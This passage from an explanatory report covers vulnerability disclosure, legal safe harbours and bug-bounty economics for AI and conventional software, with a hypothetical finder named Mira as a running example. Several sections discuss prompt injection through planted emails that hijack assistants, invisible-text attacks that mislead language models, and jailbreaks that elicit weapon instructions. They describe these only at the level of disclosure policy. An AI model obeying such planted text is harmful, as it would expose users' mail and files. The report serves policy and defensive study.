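But these are Google's own figures, and they include no comparison group of similar flaws reported without a deadline. Developers may have become faster over those years for other reasons. The counts also cover only reports marked as new or fixed, so they appear to leave out those that developers refused to act on. The team acknowledges that some developers put its reports ahead of others that carry no deadline. Some of the gain may therefore come from delaying fixes for flaws reported by people with less influence than Google, including students like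 Mira.

Researchers studying the economics of disclosure have asked whether looking for flaws is worthwhile. Eric Rescorla argued that finding and patching vulnerabilities had little long-term value. Ozment (2005) replied with evidence from Microsoft's security bulletins, in which just under 8% of vulnerabilities had more than one credited finder. He took this as a reason for disclosure policies that push developers to patch sooner, though he called his results inconclusive and acknowledged that publication may sometimes not be the best course. His data help show whether others find the same flaws, but not how much faster developers work under pressure.

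AI developers have sometimes been slow to act as well. Piao and colleagues describe a research team that told several providers that a single invisible change to a text could mislead their commercial language models. The team received little response, and most providers had not fixed the problem at the time. This is only one case, but it involves the kind of learned behaviour for which developers have the fewest established procedures.

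### Whether publication helps users more than attackers

Google Project Zero defends publishing unfixed flaws on the grounds that its reports usually describe only one of several flaws an attacker would need to combine, and that turning a report into a reliable attack takes considerable work. Anyone able to do that work could usually have found another way in. Vendors also tend to release a fix soon after missing a deadline, so attackers have little time to use the flaw.

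In Ablon and Bogart's data, Busby's developers took a median of 22 days to turn a vulnerability into a working exploit, and needed a week or less for almost a third of them. A fix that comes within a few days of publication will arrive before most attackers have a working exploit, but a two-month wait will give a skilled team plenty of time to build one.

Publishing the details of a flaw is easier to justify after a fix. Attackers can learn about the flaw by studying the patch, so secrecy mostly keeps the details from defenders, who have less time to do the same. Administrators can use the details to judge how urgent an update is or to watch for attacks. JKU Institute of Networks and Security's *Disclosing Proof-of-Concept (PoC) Exploits for Vulnerabilities* goes further and favours publishing complete exploits, provided that the developer has had notice and everyone has had reasonable time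 to patch. The author, writing as a defender, explains that a working exploit is the best test of whether a system still has the flaw, and admits to lacking the skills to write one.

Google Project Zero itself mentions an important exception to the argument for publishing before a fix. Some attackers wait for design and logic flaws that take little further work to exploit. Mira's missing check is one such flaw. A sentence describing it is nearly all an attacker needs, and for a prompt injection or a jailbreak, the text in the report may be the whole attack.

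### Exploitarium

In June 2026 a pseudonymous researcher called bikini began publishing exploits on GitHub, a code-sharing site, without telling any of the affected projects' maintainers. The collection, named Exploitarium, started with around 15 exploits and soon had more than 30, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researcher Behind 'Exploitarium' Explains Release of Undisclosed Zero-Day Exploits*. The exploits affected open-source projects including the Linux kernel, the VLC video player and libssh2, a library for secure connections. LevelBlue's *Exploitarium* (2026) counts it as the second mass release of this kind within several weeks.

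Bikini had been through coordinated disclosure before and chose not to repeat it. They told Infosecurity Magazine that live exploits draw newcomers into security research, whereas repaired flaws are less interesting to read about and readers must install outdated software to try them. They also argued that publication speeds up patching and so limits attackers who may already know about a flaw. "Open disclosure is better for everyone in 99% of circumstances", they said. The collection carried a warning against malicious use, but bikini said that of course it would not deter attackers.

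Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a security company that coordinates disclosures free of charge, said the company strongly encourages coordinated disclosure. He expects more releases like this one. Ethan Andrews, a security analyst at Federal Signal, thought the intent differed from that of someone releasing a kit for attackers, but called the decision risky. He also wrote and shared 44 rules for detecting attacks, so defenders got some use out of the release. Other specialists dismissed some of the findings as having little impact.

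The libssh2 exploit was the most serious. It let an attacker run code on a victim's machine before logging in, and the flaw scored 9.2 out of 10 for severity. Andrews said attackers were using it. When Infosecurity Magazine wrote about the case, the maintainers had merged a fix into their development code but were still preparing a formal release, so people who relied on official releases were exposed.

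VulnCheck credited the same flaw to another researcher, Tristan Madani, who had reported it through formal channels. The published accounts do not establish whether Madani found it independently. If so, that supports bikini's point that others may already know about the flaw, but it also means the flaw would have been reported privately even without the public exploit.

A second flaw shows how confusing an uncoordinated release can be. SC Media reported that attackers were exploiting one of Exploitarium's vulnerabilities in Gitea, a program for hosting code, and that Gitea had released a patch. Field Effect, a security company, found that this was a different vulnerability, which another researcher had reported privately. The one in Exploitarium affected a companion program, and public advisories did not identify a fixed version. An administrator who read only SC Media's report could have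 installed the patch and wrongly assumed the Exploitarium flaw was fixed.

Bikini's claim about faster patching is plausible for libssh2, but it does not justify giving no notice. The maintainers had no chance to show whether they would have delayed. Bikini could have reported all of the flaws privately with a 90-day or even a 14-day deadline, then published whatever remained unfixed. Newcomers would have had the same exploits to study a few months later, though they would sometimes have had to install an old version. The 99% figure is also weak support for giving no notice, because a single severe flaw can do more harm than dozens of minor ones.

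### What a deadline does for a hosted service

Google Project Zero waits 30 days after a fix before publishing so that people have time to install it, but a chat service's users have nothing to install because the developer runs the software. Once Mira's developer has added the missing check and she has confirmed that it works, she could publish the same day without putting those users at further risk. The main reason to wait is that other services may have the same flaw. In that case, she or a coordinator such as CERT/CC should contact those developers first.

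A publication deadline can still put pressure on the developer before the flaw is fixed. The developer of a hosted service can often respond faster than a maker of installed software, because its engineers can switch off a feature for everyone while they work on the repair. If a flaw in file attachments lets strangers read each other's documents, the developer can disable attachments on any day from the first to the 90th. If it left them running, it would have to explain why once the flaw was published.

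Users can do far less with the news. They might stop using the service or delete their files, though somebody may already have copied them. But anyone who reads Mira's description of the flaw could start fetching files. If the deadline passes, she would do better to publish a warning than a full description. She could name the affected feature, give the date of her report and tell users what to switch off, but leave out the method. A company could then disconnect its staff's mailboxes from an assistant without learning how the attack works.

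The early notices in Google Project Zero's trial are similar but leave out the advice. Willis concedes that they may only draw unwelcome attention to developers when nobody else can fix the flaw. Most chat services are in that position. A notice about a flaw in ChatGPT would help users if it named a connector they could turn off, but would be almost useless to them if it left the flaw unspecified.

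Demonstrating a flaw publicly on a hosted service also means exploiting it on somebody else's live system, and the operator may suspend the person's account. Someone who publishes an exploit for a program on their own computer does not run that risk. GitHub's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* describes a user who reported one vulnerability privately and worked with the company on a fix. Two days later he found another and exploited it on the live site without warning. GitHub suspended his account while it investigated, then concluded that he had meant no harm.

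A finder who wants a reward may be unable to set a deadline for publication. For example, OpenAI's bounty rules forbid the finder to publish without authorisation, even if OpenAI misses its 90-day target for giving it. Google Project Zero's researchers can threaten to publish partly because they don't depend on the developer's money.

### Flaws that retraining only reduces

Deadlines are based on the assumption that a flaw is either fixed or not, but much of what a language model does wrong can be partly fixed. Suppose a planted email hijacks an assistant on half of all attempts, and retraining brings that down to 5%. That is real progress, but an attacker can still succeed by sending more emails. Publishing the email's wording would help that attacker, but waiting for a complete fix could mean never publishing.

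Google Project Zero's rule for flaws that a developer refuses to fix also works poorly for jailbreaks. Google and OpenAI exclude most jailbreaks from their bounties, so a finder might conclude that a jailbreak needs no secrecy because the developer won't treat it as a vulnerability. But publishing a jailbreak that reliably produces instructions for a biological weapon would be dangerous.

For such flaws, the finder and the developer could agree on a test instead of waiting for a complete fix. They would choose a set of attempts, measure how often the attack succeeds, and set a date to measure again. On that date, the finder would publish both success rates, the products affected and any precautions users can take, but withhold the attack's wording for as long as it still works. This would give the developer a deadline for showing progress and let customers decide whether a 5% success rate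 was acceptable for an assistant that reads their mail.

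## Permission to test someone else's service

To measure how often a planted email hijacks a chat assistant, a finder has to send every attempt to the developer's machines. A finder testing a video player can install it on a laptop, disconnect from the internet and crash the player repeatedly without touching anyone else's computer or files. Under most computer-misuse laws, the legality of access depends on whether the computer's owner has allowed it, so someone testing on their own laptop needs nobody else's permission. Mira needed the developer's permission because her requests went to the developer's machines.

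AI researchers can sometimes test models on their own machines too. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, report that many prefer Meta's Llama models because they can download and attack them without losing an account. But a chat service also has filters, stored files and links to users' mailboxes, which researchers can test only on the provider's systems. Local testing can also carry legal risk, because licence terms and copyright law can restrict what people do with software on their own machines.

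### What a finder risks

A developer can suspend a finder's account without going to court. Longpre and colleagues know of suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, most often at Midjourney, which repeatedly suspended an artist who had found a plagiarism problem in its image generator. Suspensions can cost hundreds of dollars in lost subscriptions, and bans on credit cards and email addresses make it hard to open a new account. The researchers withhold most other cases to protect the people involved, so outsiders cannot tell how common suspensions are. They also say OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely.

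Testing may also breach the terms that every user accepts. Large developers' terms forbid most jailbreaks. Longpre and Appel point out in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that bans on "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection" can also deter ordinary testing if a company reads them broadly. The company could close the tester's account and sue for breach of contract.

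Testing someone else's service can risk prosecution under computer-misuse law. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986 covers unauthorised access to a computer and also allows private lawsuits. In Bradbury's *Hacking the CFAA*, Andrew Crocker of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, complains that the Act does not define authorisation. OpenAI has already alleged in court that the New York Times's research into its model amounted to hacking, when it sought to have the newspaper's copyright lawsuit dismissed.

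Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 is also broad. According to Raywood's *Computer Misuse Act Conundrums*, people commit the basic offence if they make a computer do anything with intent to access a program or data, have no authority to access it, and know they have none. They need not cause any damage. If Mira had typed in a stranger's file number out of curiosity, she would probably have met all three conditions. Requesting a file she had uploaded herself carried much less legal risk.

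Copyright law can apply even when the finder owns the computer. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Exemptions to Prohibition Against Circumvention of Technological Measures* (2024) explains that section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) generally forbids people to get round technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. Breaking this rule can be a crime if done wilfully and for "commercial advantage or private financial gain". Anyone who lives on bounties would want to ask a lawyer whether that phrase covers their work.

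Privacy law becomes relevant when a test exposes real users' data. If Mira's request had retrieved a stranger's tax return, she would have had that person's data, and the developer might have had to report her access as a data breach. HackerOne, a bounty platform like Bugcrowd, notes that some privacy laws do not clearly define a reportable breach. It advises companies to authorise good-faith testing in advance, partly because this may help them distinguish a test from a breach.

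A few tests can be illegal even with the company's permission. In some places it is a crime to knowingly generate certain images or videos, whatever the purpose, so a researcher who checks whether a model will produce them could break the law if it does.

### What US authorities have decided

On 19 May 2022 the US Justice Department told its prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). The policy covers people who access a computer solely to test for, investigate or correct a security flaw, who take care to avoid harm, and who use what they learn mainly to improve security. Bradbury traces the policy partly to the Supreme Court's ruling in *Van Buren v. United States*, which he reads as barring CFAA prosecutions merely for breaking an organisation's terms of service. This reasoning helps someone who jailbreaks a chatbot from their own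 account more than someone who opens other people's files.

The policy did not change the CFAA. A later administration could withdraw the policy, companies can still sue, and state prosecutors have their own computer-crime laws. The policy also refers to security flaws, which may not include a chatbot's biased or dangerous answers. HackerOne asked the department how the policy applies to AI. In January 2026, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, Ilona Cohen, said that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research", and the department had issued no further guidance, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*.

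Researchers have also asked for an exemption from section 1201. The Librarian of Congress considers exemptions every three years, and one for good-faith security research already existed. The researchers wanted another for work on the "trustworthiness" of AI, including research into biased, sexually explicit or copyright-infringing output. In October 2024 the Librarian refused, on the recommendation of the Register of Copyrights, Shira Perlmutter. Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* reports that Perlmutter found the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control of their online platforms, not from section 1201, and suggested that legislators or another agency might be better placed to act. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reports that Suzy Wilson of the Copyright Office said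 the decision was not a judgement on the research itself.

The refusal does not mean that jailbreaking violates copyright law. Perlmutter's reasoning suggests that section 1201 is a smaller obstacle than the researchers feared, but they still have no exemption to rely on if a company sues. She was right that an exemption would not have solved their most immediate problem, because it could not have stopped Midjourney from closing an account. The next round of exemptions is due in 2027.

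### The UK and the EU

Britain is still working out how to protect researchers. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, promised a statutory defence, which is a defence written into law that an accused person can use in court. In May 2026 the government included reform of the Computer Misuse Act in its planned National Security Bill, according to Computer Weekly's *Computer Misuse Act reform to move forward in National Security Bill*. The article describes how police came to the door of Simon Whittaker, a Belfast security consultant, after somebody wrongly connected his research with the 2017 WannaCry attack.

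The planned defence may help very few people. *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one*, published by The Record, cites sources briefed on the defence who said it would cover only the scanning of internet-facing systems, done in person by British nationals with a particular professional accreditation. About 300 people hold that accreditation, or 0.4% of the country's cyber security workforce. Mira and most bounty hunters would not qualify. It is also unclear whether a qualified researcher could use an AI agent for the testing. The Home Office said in May that it was still refining the proposal.

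Even the 300 would have to stop as soon as they identified a vulnerability, before confirming it was real. Companies routinely want proof, and Anthropic requires a working demonstration with every bounty report. A British finder who produced one would have to rely on Anthropic's permission rather than the new defence. Without permission, finders would still depend on prosecutors' restraint. One researcher told The Record that a senior police officer had said not to worry, because prosecutors would consider the public interest. Researchers and industry groups replied that nobody can build a business or get professional insurance on that basis.

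In the EU, a finder's protection depends on national law. Portugal changed its cybercrime law in 2025 so that courts will not punish good-faith testing that meets certain conditions, even without the owner's explicit permission. According to Computer Weekly's *CYBERUK ’26* (2026), finders must act only to find vulnerabilities, report them immediately, do no harm, and delete any data within 10 days after the problem is dealt with. Mira's test appears to meet these conditions.

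Whether German law adequately protects security researchers is disputed. CyberUp, a British campaign for reform, lists Germany with Portugal, Belgium, France and Malta among the countries that already protect security professionals. But *Reform des Computerstrafrechts* (Petersen, Dönnebrink and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the German Informatics Society, still calls for changes to the criminal law. It also examines whether trade-secret and copyright law could cause legal trouble for people who find flaws. The society is probably the better guide to German law, because CyberUp has an interest in making Britain look behind other countries.

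### What Anthropic promises

Because the law is uneven, people who find flaws depend heavily on what each developer promises. Anthropic's bounty runs on HackerOne, and its policy of 7 May 2026 contains a two-sentence safe harbour. Anthropic promises not to take legal action over research and disclosure that it judges, "in our sole determination", to be a good-faith effort to follow its rules.

Those rules exclude people on sanctions lists and residents of countries under US sanctions. They require everyone else to comply with all applicable laws. That condition is awkward because finders most need a safe harbour when it is unclear whether a test is legal.

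Anthropic lets finders go only as far as they need to prove that a flaw exists. They may attack only their own accounts, must not keep any data they find, and must report any data they come across by accident. They may not trick Anthropic's staff or disrupt its service. They have to register with a HackerOne email address and label their requests with their username, which should help Anthropic tell them from attackers. Mira's test with two accounts would fit these rules. A doctoral student might be less protected, because Anthropic expects finders to test for the "sole purpose" of finding and reporting vulnerabilities, and a thesis is arguably a second purpose.

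Finders can lose the protection if they make threats or demand payment as a condition of disclosure. Anthropic says it supports publication and only wants to coordinate the timing, but finders must wait for its written confirmation before telling anyone else about a flaw. As with OpenAI's bounty, this means they can't publish at a fixed deadline without permission, and Anthropic might treat even announcing a deadline as a threat. Finders may still report similar flaws in other companies' services. Anthropic can change the policy at any time, but the old version still applies to vulnerabilities that finders have already disclosed.

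GitHub treats research that follows its policy as "authorized" under the CFAA and other computer-use laws, waives copyright claims for bypassing its technical protections, and allows limited exceptions to its site rules. Anthropic's policy makes none of these commitments and does not promise to keep a finder's account open. Jailbreaks are outside the scope of Anthropic's programme. The company asks people to report them by email, but does not say whether its safe harbour covers the testing that produced them.

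Even a generous safe harbour binds only the company that offers it. Prosecutors can still bring a case that the company does not want, and users can complain or sue if a finder opened their files. A test may also involve machines that belong to someone else. If a finder sends her own Gmail account an email with planted instructions to see whether another company's assistant will obey them, that company cannot give her permission on Google's behalf. Anthropic's policy also acknowledges that a court could order the company to reveal a finder's name.

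Written permission can still help against a prosecutor. The CFAA offence depends on a lack of authorisation, so a company's statement that it authorised the test is strong evidence for the defence. GitHub's explicit authorisation is therefore more useful to a finder than Anthropic's promise not to sue.

### A safe harbour for AI research

In March 2024 Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI developers make two commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, a developer would not sue people who followed its disclosure rules, and would treat their access as authorised. Under a technical safe harbour, it would make all reasonable efforts not to penalise their accounts. Both would cover jailbreaks and any other behaviour the developer's usage policy forbids. The developer would also give up the right to be the only judge of whether someone acted in good faith. Anthropic and Meta claimed that right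 at the time, and Anthropic still does.

The proposal offers two ways to protect researchers' accounts. Universities or nonprofit groups could vet researchers in advance, give them traceable access keys and take responsibility for any misuse. The University of Michigan has already played a similar role for research on Meta's social media data. Alternatively, a developer could let suspended researchers appeal, give reasons for its decisions and restore accounts it had wrongly closed. Longpre and colleagues admit vetting could fail if developers chose only a few partners or left out their critics.

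Their case for both commitments rests partly on informal conversations among themselves and colleagues. They acknowledge that this sample leaves out people who were too worried to do the research at all. The conversations show that some researchers hold back for fear of losing access, but not how many.

The main objection is that bad actors would claim good faith. Someone caught extracting instructions for a weapon could call it research. The British government reportedly has a similar worry about a broad statutory defence. Longpre and colleagues reply that a court or reviewer would decide afterwards whether someone was protected, based on what they did rather than who they claimed to be. Someone who kept other users' data or broke the disclosure rules would get no protection, and anything already illegal would stay illegal. British industry representatives add that countries with more permissive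 laws have not reported difficulty prosecuting cybercriminals.

The reply is convincing for lawsuits, which come after the testing, when the developer can check its logs to see what the person did. It is weaker for account suspensions, because a developer may have only minutes to decide whether to block someone asking about a pathogen. If it lets the person continue and later discovers bad faith, it cannot take the answer back. Vetting in advance is safer for such dangerous tests, while an appeal after a suspension should be enough for research on bias or rude language. But vetting would do little for people like Mira, who come across a flaw before anyone has approved them as researchers.

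Developers have taken up parts of the proposal. After reading an early draft, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", though Longpre and colleagues thought it was still unclear which activities this covered. A later paper by 34 authors, which Longpre and Appel summarise, asks companies not to take legal action unless there is evidence that a finder broke the rules. Anthropic's wording, by contrast, lets the company simply decide that the finder did not act in good faith.

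In January 2026 HackerOne introduced a standard safe harbour for AI research, which its customers can adopt alongside the one it has offered for conventional security research since 2022. Companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, refrain from legal action, grant limited exemptions from their terms, and support researchers if third parties pursue them (HackerOne, 2026). HackerOne advises that a company should not decide alone what counts as good faith, or withdraw protection retroactively. HackerOne does not mention account suspensions in its announcement, although an exemption from the terms might prevent some of them.

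Companies can choose whether to adopt the standard safe harbours. HackerOne's record of Anthropic's May 2026 policy lists neither, so Anthropic seems to rely on its own wording. The AI safe harbour covers only systems that the adopting company owns or controls, and it does not expand the list of systems open to testing. A finder who tests a system that is not on that list, as Hacktron did with a forum outside OpenAI's scope, may have to depend on the company's goodwill.

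Shared wording also doesn't settle what counts as harm. HackerOne defines good-faith research as work designed to avoid harm to individuals or the public. IBM (2025) uses nearly the same definition but adds IBM to the parties that researchers must avoid harming. Under that definition, a company could argue that an accurate but embarrassing publication had harmed it.

### How many vendors offer one

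Piao and colleagues found a safe harbour in 67% of the 48 vendor policies that mentioned AI vulnerabilities and in 18% of the 120 that did not. That works out to about 54 policies, or roughly a fifth of all the vendors in the study, counting those with no reporting channel.

Writing about AI probably does not itself lead companies to protect finders. The policies that mentioned AI were also more complete in most other ways. For example, 65% of them included commitments such as response times, compared with 31% of the rest. Companies with experienced security teams are likely to write about both AI and legal protection. The group that did not mention AI may include the 21 vendors that published little more than a contact address. Excluding them would raise the group's rate of legal protection only to about 22%, so they explain little of the gap.

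The 67% also does not measure protection for AI research. Piao and colleagues identified safe harbours mainly from the policies' headings, and a vendor can mention AI only to exclude jailbreaks while protecting people who report conventional flaws. Few policies name the laws that worry finders. Among policies that did not mention AI vulnerabilities, only 9% referred to specific laws such as the CFAA or the DMCA.

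## What a bounty pays for and how its price is set

A bounty pays finders for their time, whereas a safe harbour only protects them from punishment. The developer may want several things in return, and a payment that is enough for one can be far too little for another.

### What the developer wants for its money

Search effort is the most expensive part of what a bounty pays for. Mira came across her flaw with a few clicks, but a flaw in a well-defended sign-in system may take weeks to find, and many searches turn up nothing. Bounties pay only for successful searches, so people who hunt for a living need rewards large enough to cover the weeks in which they earn nothing.

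The developer also wants a report its engineers can use. Since November 2026, OpenAI has paid more for a reliable proof of concept, a working demonstration of the flaw. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, the company says such a demonstration isolates the bug, shows when an attacker could exploit it and makes the impact clear. Three of the vendors that Piao and colleagues studied also ask finders to propose a remedy. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) predicts that the price gap between unproven and validated reports will widen as AI makes unproven ones easy to produce.

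A bounty can also pay for a finder's silence, and under OpenAI's rules the finder may have to stay silent even after the flaw is fixed. Adam Uzonyi, who reported a privacy flaw in ChatGPT, writes that OpenAI had already fixed it and paid him when it told him what he could say in public. Until the company finished its analysis, he could say only that he had submitted a report and received an award (Uzonyi (2026), in *URGENT*). However, developers cannot check whether a finder has told someone privately.

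Finally, the developer wants good finders to come back. Someone who has spent a month learning how ChatGPT handles logins will probably find the next login flaw faster than a newcomer. OpenAI now has a five-tier loyalty programme that pays larger bonuses at higher tiers.

### The finder's choice

Suppose a finder already has a flaw and is deciding whether to report it or sell it. Reporting is the better choice if

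*aB* + *R* > *sM* − *L*

On the left, *a* is the chance that the developer accepts the report, *B* is the bounty, and *R* is the value to the finder of a better reputation and a clear conscience. On the right, *s* is the chance of finding a buyer, *M* is the market price, and *L* is the expected legal and moral burden of selling. All the figures in the examples below are invented.

Mira has found a flaw and thinks she has an 80% chance of getting a $5,000 bounty for reporting it. She values the credit at $1,000, so reporting is worth $5,000 to her (0.8 × 5,000 + 1,000). She might have a 25% chance of selling the flaw for $40,000, worth $10,000 on average, but she counts the risk of prosecution and the guilt as a $15,000 loss. Selling is therefore worth minus $5,000 to her, so she reports the flaw.

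Another finder has the same flaw but lives where prosecution is unlikely and has few scruples, so *L* is only $2,000. Selling is now worth $8,000, and this finder sells. To change that decision, the developer would have to offer more than $8,750. If poor triage led it to accept only 40% of sound reports, it would have to offer more than $17,500. Halving the chance of acceptance doubles the bounty needed, so a developer that handles reports badly has to offer higher bounties.

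A bounty cannot compete with every offer. If the market price were $1 million, the second finder would need a bounty of more than $308,750. At such prices, the developer relies mostly on finders' consciences, their fear of the law and the difficulty of finding a buyer.

The inequality covers only the choice between reporting and selling. Mira could also do nothing about the flaw, and if that is her alternative to reporting, the reward only has to make up for the effort of writing the report. The inequality also leaves out the legal risk of reporting.

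More importantly, the inequality applies only to someone who has already found a flaw. A professional who hasn't found one must also decide whether to look. Suppose a search takes 100 hours, the professional values each hour at $50, and the chance of finding a serious flaw is 20%. With the same acceptance rate and the same $1,000 for reputation, the search pays only if 0.2 × (0.8*B* + 1,000) exceeds 5,000, which requires a bounty above $30,000. Mira would report the same flaw for $5,000 because she has already found it.

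The published maximum is a poor guide to *B*. When OpenAI opened its bounty in April 2023, it offered up to $20,000, but its first payouts averaged $1,287.50. Fortune (2023) found that most were between $200 and $300.

### What Google got for higher rewards

If professionals respond to money in this way, higher rewards should bring in more of the flaws that are hard to find. This is difficult to test because a company may raise its rewards just as it launches a product or attracts more attention. Earlier researchers had to use observational data, which made it hard to separate cause from effect. Sridhar and Ng, for example, built their 2021 economic model of bounties from HackerOne data.

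Google provided a better test in July 2024, when it changed rewards that had stayed much the same since 2013. It raised the maximum for flaws in its most important systems, which it calls Tier 0, from $31,337 to $101,010 and left the lowest tier unchanged. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) examined 957 distinct vulnerabilities that 487 people reported to the affected programmes in 2023 and 2024. It compared monthly numbers before and after the change, both for these programmes and for two other Google programmes whose rewards had stayed the same.

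The table gives their monthly averages. *Elasticity* is the percentage change in the number of flaws divided by the percentage change in the average payment, so 1 means the two grew by the same percentage. High-merit reports are those Google's reviewers marked as exceptionally good. The severe and high-merit groups can overlap.

| Flaws | Per month before | Per month after | Average payment before | Average payment after | Elasticity |
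|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 35.4 | 48.3 | $1,507 | $4,175 | 0.21 |
| High or critical severity | 9.9 | 15.3 | $2,292 | $7,558 | 0.24 |
| High merit | 1.5 | 4.7 | $5,064 | $13,017 | 1.34 |

Tier 0 flaws responded most strongly. Google received three more of them a month, and their share of all flaws rose from about 1% to about 7%. Wang and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 7.24, but so few of these flaws were reported that the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 2.2 to 32. For high-merit reports the range is 0.36 to 5.39, so these may not have grown faster than the payments.

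The higher rewards may not have caused all of this growth. The researchers fitted one trend line to the months before July 2024 and another to the months after, then measured the jump between them. For all flaws combined, the jump was small enough to be due to chance. For Tier 0 it was 2.3 flaws a month, which would be unlikely without a real change (p = 0.028). The researchers call this their closest evidence of cause and effect, but they ran the test on several groups of flaws, which makes one low p-value less persuasive. When they left out flaws in Google's cloud products, the overall increase disappeared, but the increases in Tier 0 and high-merit flaws remained.

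Average payments are also an imperfect measure of price. They rise when the reported flaws are more serious, even if the reward for each kind of flaw stays the same. In the two programmes with unchanged rewards, the average payment rose by 76%. Some of the 177% rise in the programmes whose rewards Google changed may also reflect a different mix of flaws, which would make the elasticities in the table somewhat inaccurate.

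After Google raised its rewards, about as many people as before sent in their first report each month, but a small group of these newcomers was unusually productive. Finders who already knew the programme also turned to harder targets, and the share of Tier 2 flaws fell by about half. Wang and colleagues explain this by dividing finders into professionals, who treat security research as a major source of income, and incidental finders, who come across a flaw while using a product. Mira is an incidental finder. Once the reward is worth the trouble of writing a report, more money has little effect on people like her.

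The study covers only six months after the change, and most of its authors work at Google. It ends before AI tools for finding flaws became popular in 2025, so a similar increase today might produce a very different result. It does not show whether Google's own staff would have found the same flaws a little later. Even so, it gives developers good reason to raise the top rewards first, since that is where the extra money seems to have changed what finders did.

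### What an additional flaw costs

Multiplying the averages in the table shows that Google's monthly spending on rewards rose from about $53,000 to about $202,000, for 13 more flaws a month. Each additional flaw therefore cost about $11,500, nearly eight times the old average payment, because Google paid the higher rates for all the other flaws too. The same calculation gives about $17,000 for each additional flaw of high or critical severity.

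Piao and colleagues cite earlier research which found that bounties often cost less than a company's own spending on security. Google's figures allow a rough comparison, although they leave out the cost of the staff who sort the reports. If a hired tester cost $20,000 a month (an invented figure), Google's reward budget would have paid for fewer than three testers before the increase and ten after it. To match the bounty, each tester would have had to find about 13 distinct flaws a month before the increase and about five after it.

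The additional money alone would have paid for about seven testers, who would have needed to find fewer than two flaws each a month to match the 13 additional flaws. On these assumptions, the bounty as a whole was a bargain, but the increase could have cost more than hiring testers. The increase did bring in more serious flaws.

A hired tester costs the same in a month without findings, whereas a bounty programme then costs little more than the staff who run it. But the developer can assign a hired tester to a dull part of the system that outsiders ignore, and can share the source code. OpenAI used both methods in November 2026, when it raised its bounties and brought in Cathedral Systems, an outside security firm, to test its defences, according to TechRadar's *'Traditional cyber defenses alone are no longer sufficient'*.

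### Current reward schedules

The largest developers now publish similar top rewards for conventional security flaws, and much smaller ones for most flaws in AI behaviour.

| Programme | Flaws that earn the top reward | Published maximum, before bonuses |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI security bounty | Exceptional critical flaws | $100,000 |
| OpenAI security bounty | Other critical flaws in core products such as ChatGPT | $30,000 |
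| OpenAI safety bounty | Severe, consistently reproducible abuse | $7,500 |
| Google general bounty, from July 2024 | Flaws in Tier 0 systems | $101,010 |
| Google AI bounty, from October 2025 | Attacks on a victim's account or data | $20,000 |

The other large developers differ in how they set payments. Microsoft rates AI flaws on a separate severity scale. Piao and colleagues found that it had revised its AI rules, mainly those on rewards, more often than any other vendor in their study. Meta lists circumstances that reduce a payment, such as a flaw that gives only limited internal access. Anthropic requires a working demonstration for its basic reward, while OpenAI pays a bonus for one.

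OpenAI announced its new rates on 2 November 2026. The midpoints of its ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average. The base amount depends on severity, and OpenAI then multiplies it by up to three bonuses. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità* gives the company's example of an exceptional flaw in a recent feature, such as one that exposes users' messages:

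$100,000 × 1.30 × 1.15 × 1.15 = $171,925

OpenAI multiplies a bounty by 1.30 if the finder tested a feature it currently wants tested, by 1.15 for a high-quality report, and by another 1.15 if the finder is at the top loyalty tier. Together, the three bonuses raise the payment by 72% rather than 60%, because they are multiplied instead of added.

The headline figure of $172,000 comes entirely from these bonuses. OpenAI had earlier raised the maximum from $20,000 to $100,000 to reward "meaningful, high-impact security research". It presents the $172,000 as an illustration, so it may not have paid anyone that amount.

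The change in ordinary critical rewards matters more to most finders. In a second example from Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT*, the reward for a flaw that lets an attacker take over a ChatGPT account with one click rises from $6,500 to $51,577. The new figure is $30,000 multiplied by the same three bonuses, so it too assumes a loyal finder, an excellent report and a feature on OpenAI's priority list. Without the priority and loyalty bonuses, an excellent report would earn $34,500, still more than five times the old reward.

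OpenAI also applied the new ranges to reports awaiting an award and promised to make up the difference on awards from the previous 30 days. This was fair to recent finders. Back-payment also gives finders who expect a developer to raise its rewards less reason to hold back their reports until it does.

OpenAI's two programmes pay very different amounts for flaws that cause similar harm. If Mira found a missing check that exposed everyone's connected mailboxes, the security bounty could pay her $30,000 or more. If she found that a planted email reliably made the assistant forward the same mailboxes to an attacker, her report would go to the safety bounty, which pays up to $7,500 according to SecurityWeek. One possible defence is that trying planted text is easier than searching for a missing check, so the developer need not pay as much for the effort. But that would depend on the attack, and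 a finder who has spent weeks making a hijack reliable has good reason to feel underpaid. OpenAI pays much more for one narrow kind of AI flaw, offering $50,000 in a private programme for a universal jailbreak on biological risks (OpenAI (2026)).

Of the 264 vendors Piao and colleagues studied, only 33 had public bounties with visible rewards for AI vulnerabilities, and 20 of those priced AI flaws on the same scale as any others. Of the 13 with separate prices, nine paid more for AI flaws than for most conventional flaws of comparable severity, and four paid less. The nine often described their AI products as core assets. None offered more for an AI flaw than for its most severe conventional flaw.

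### Hacktron's $6,500

On 25 July 2026, three researchers at Hacktron, a security start-up, got into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees and used them to reach the company's internal code. *Hacking OpenAI* (rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob, 2026) describes how they did it. Those names are the online handles of Harsh Jaiswal, Mohan Pedhapati and Rahul Maini.

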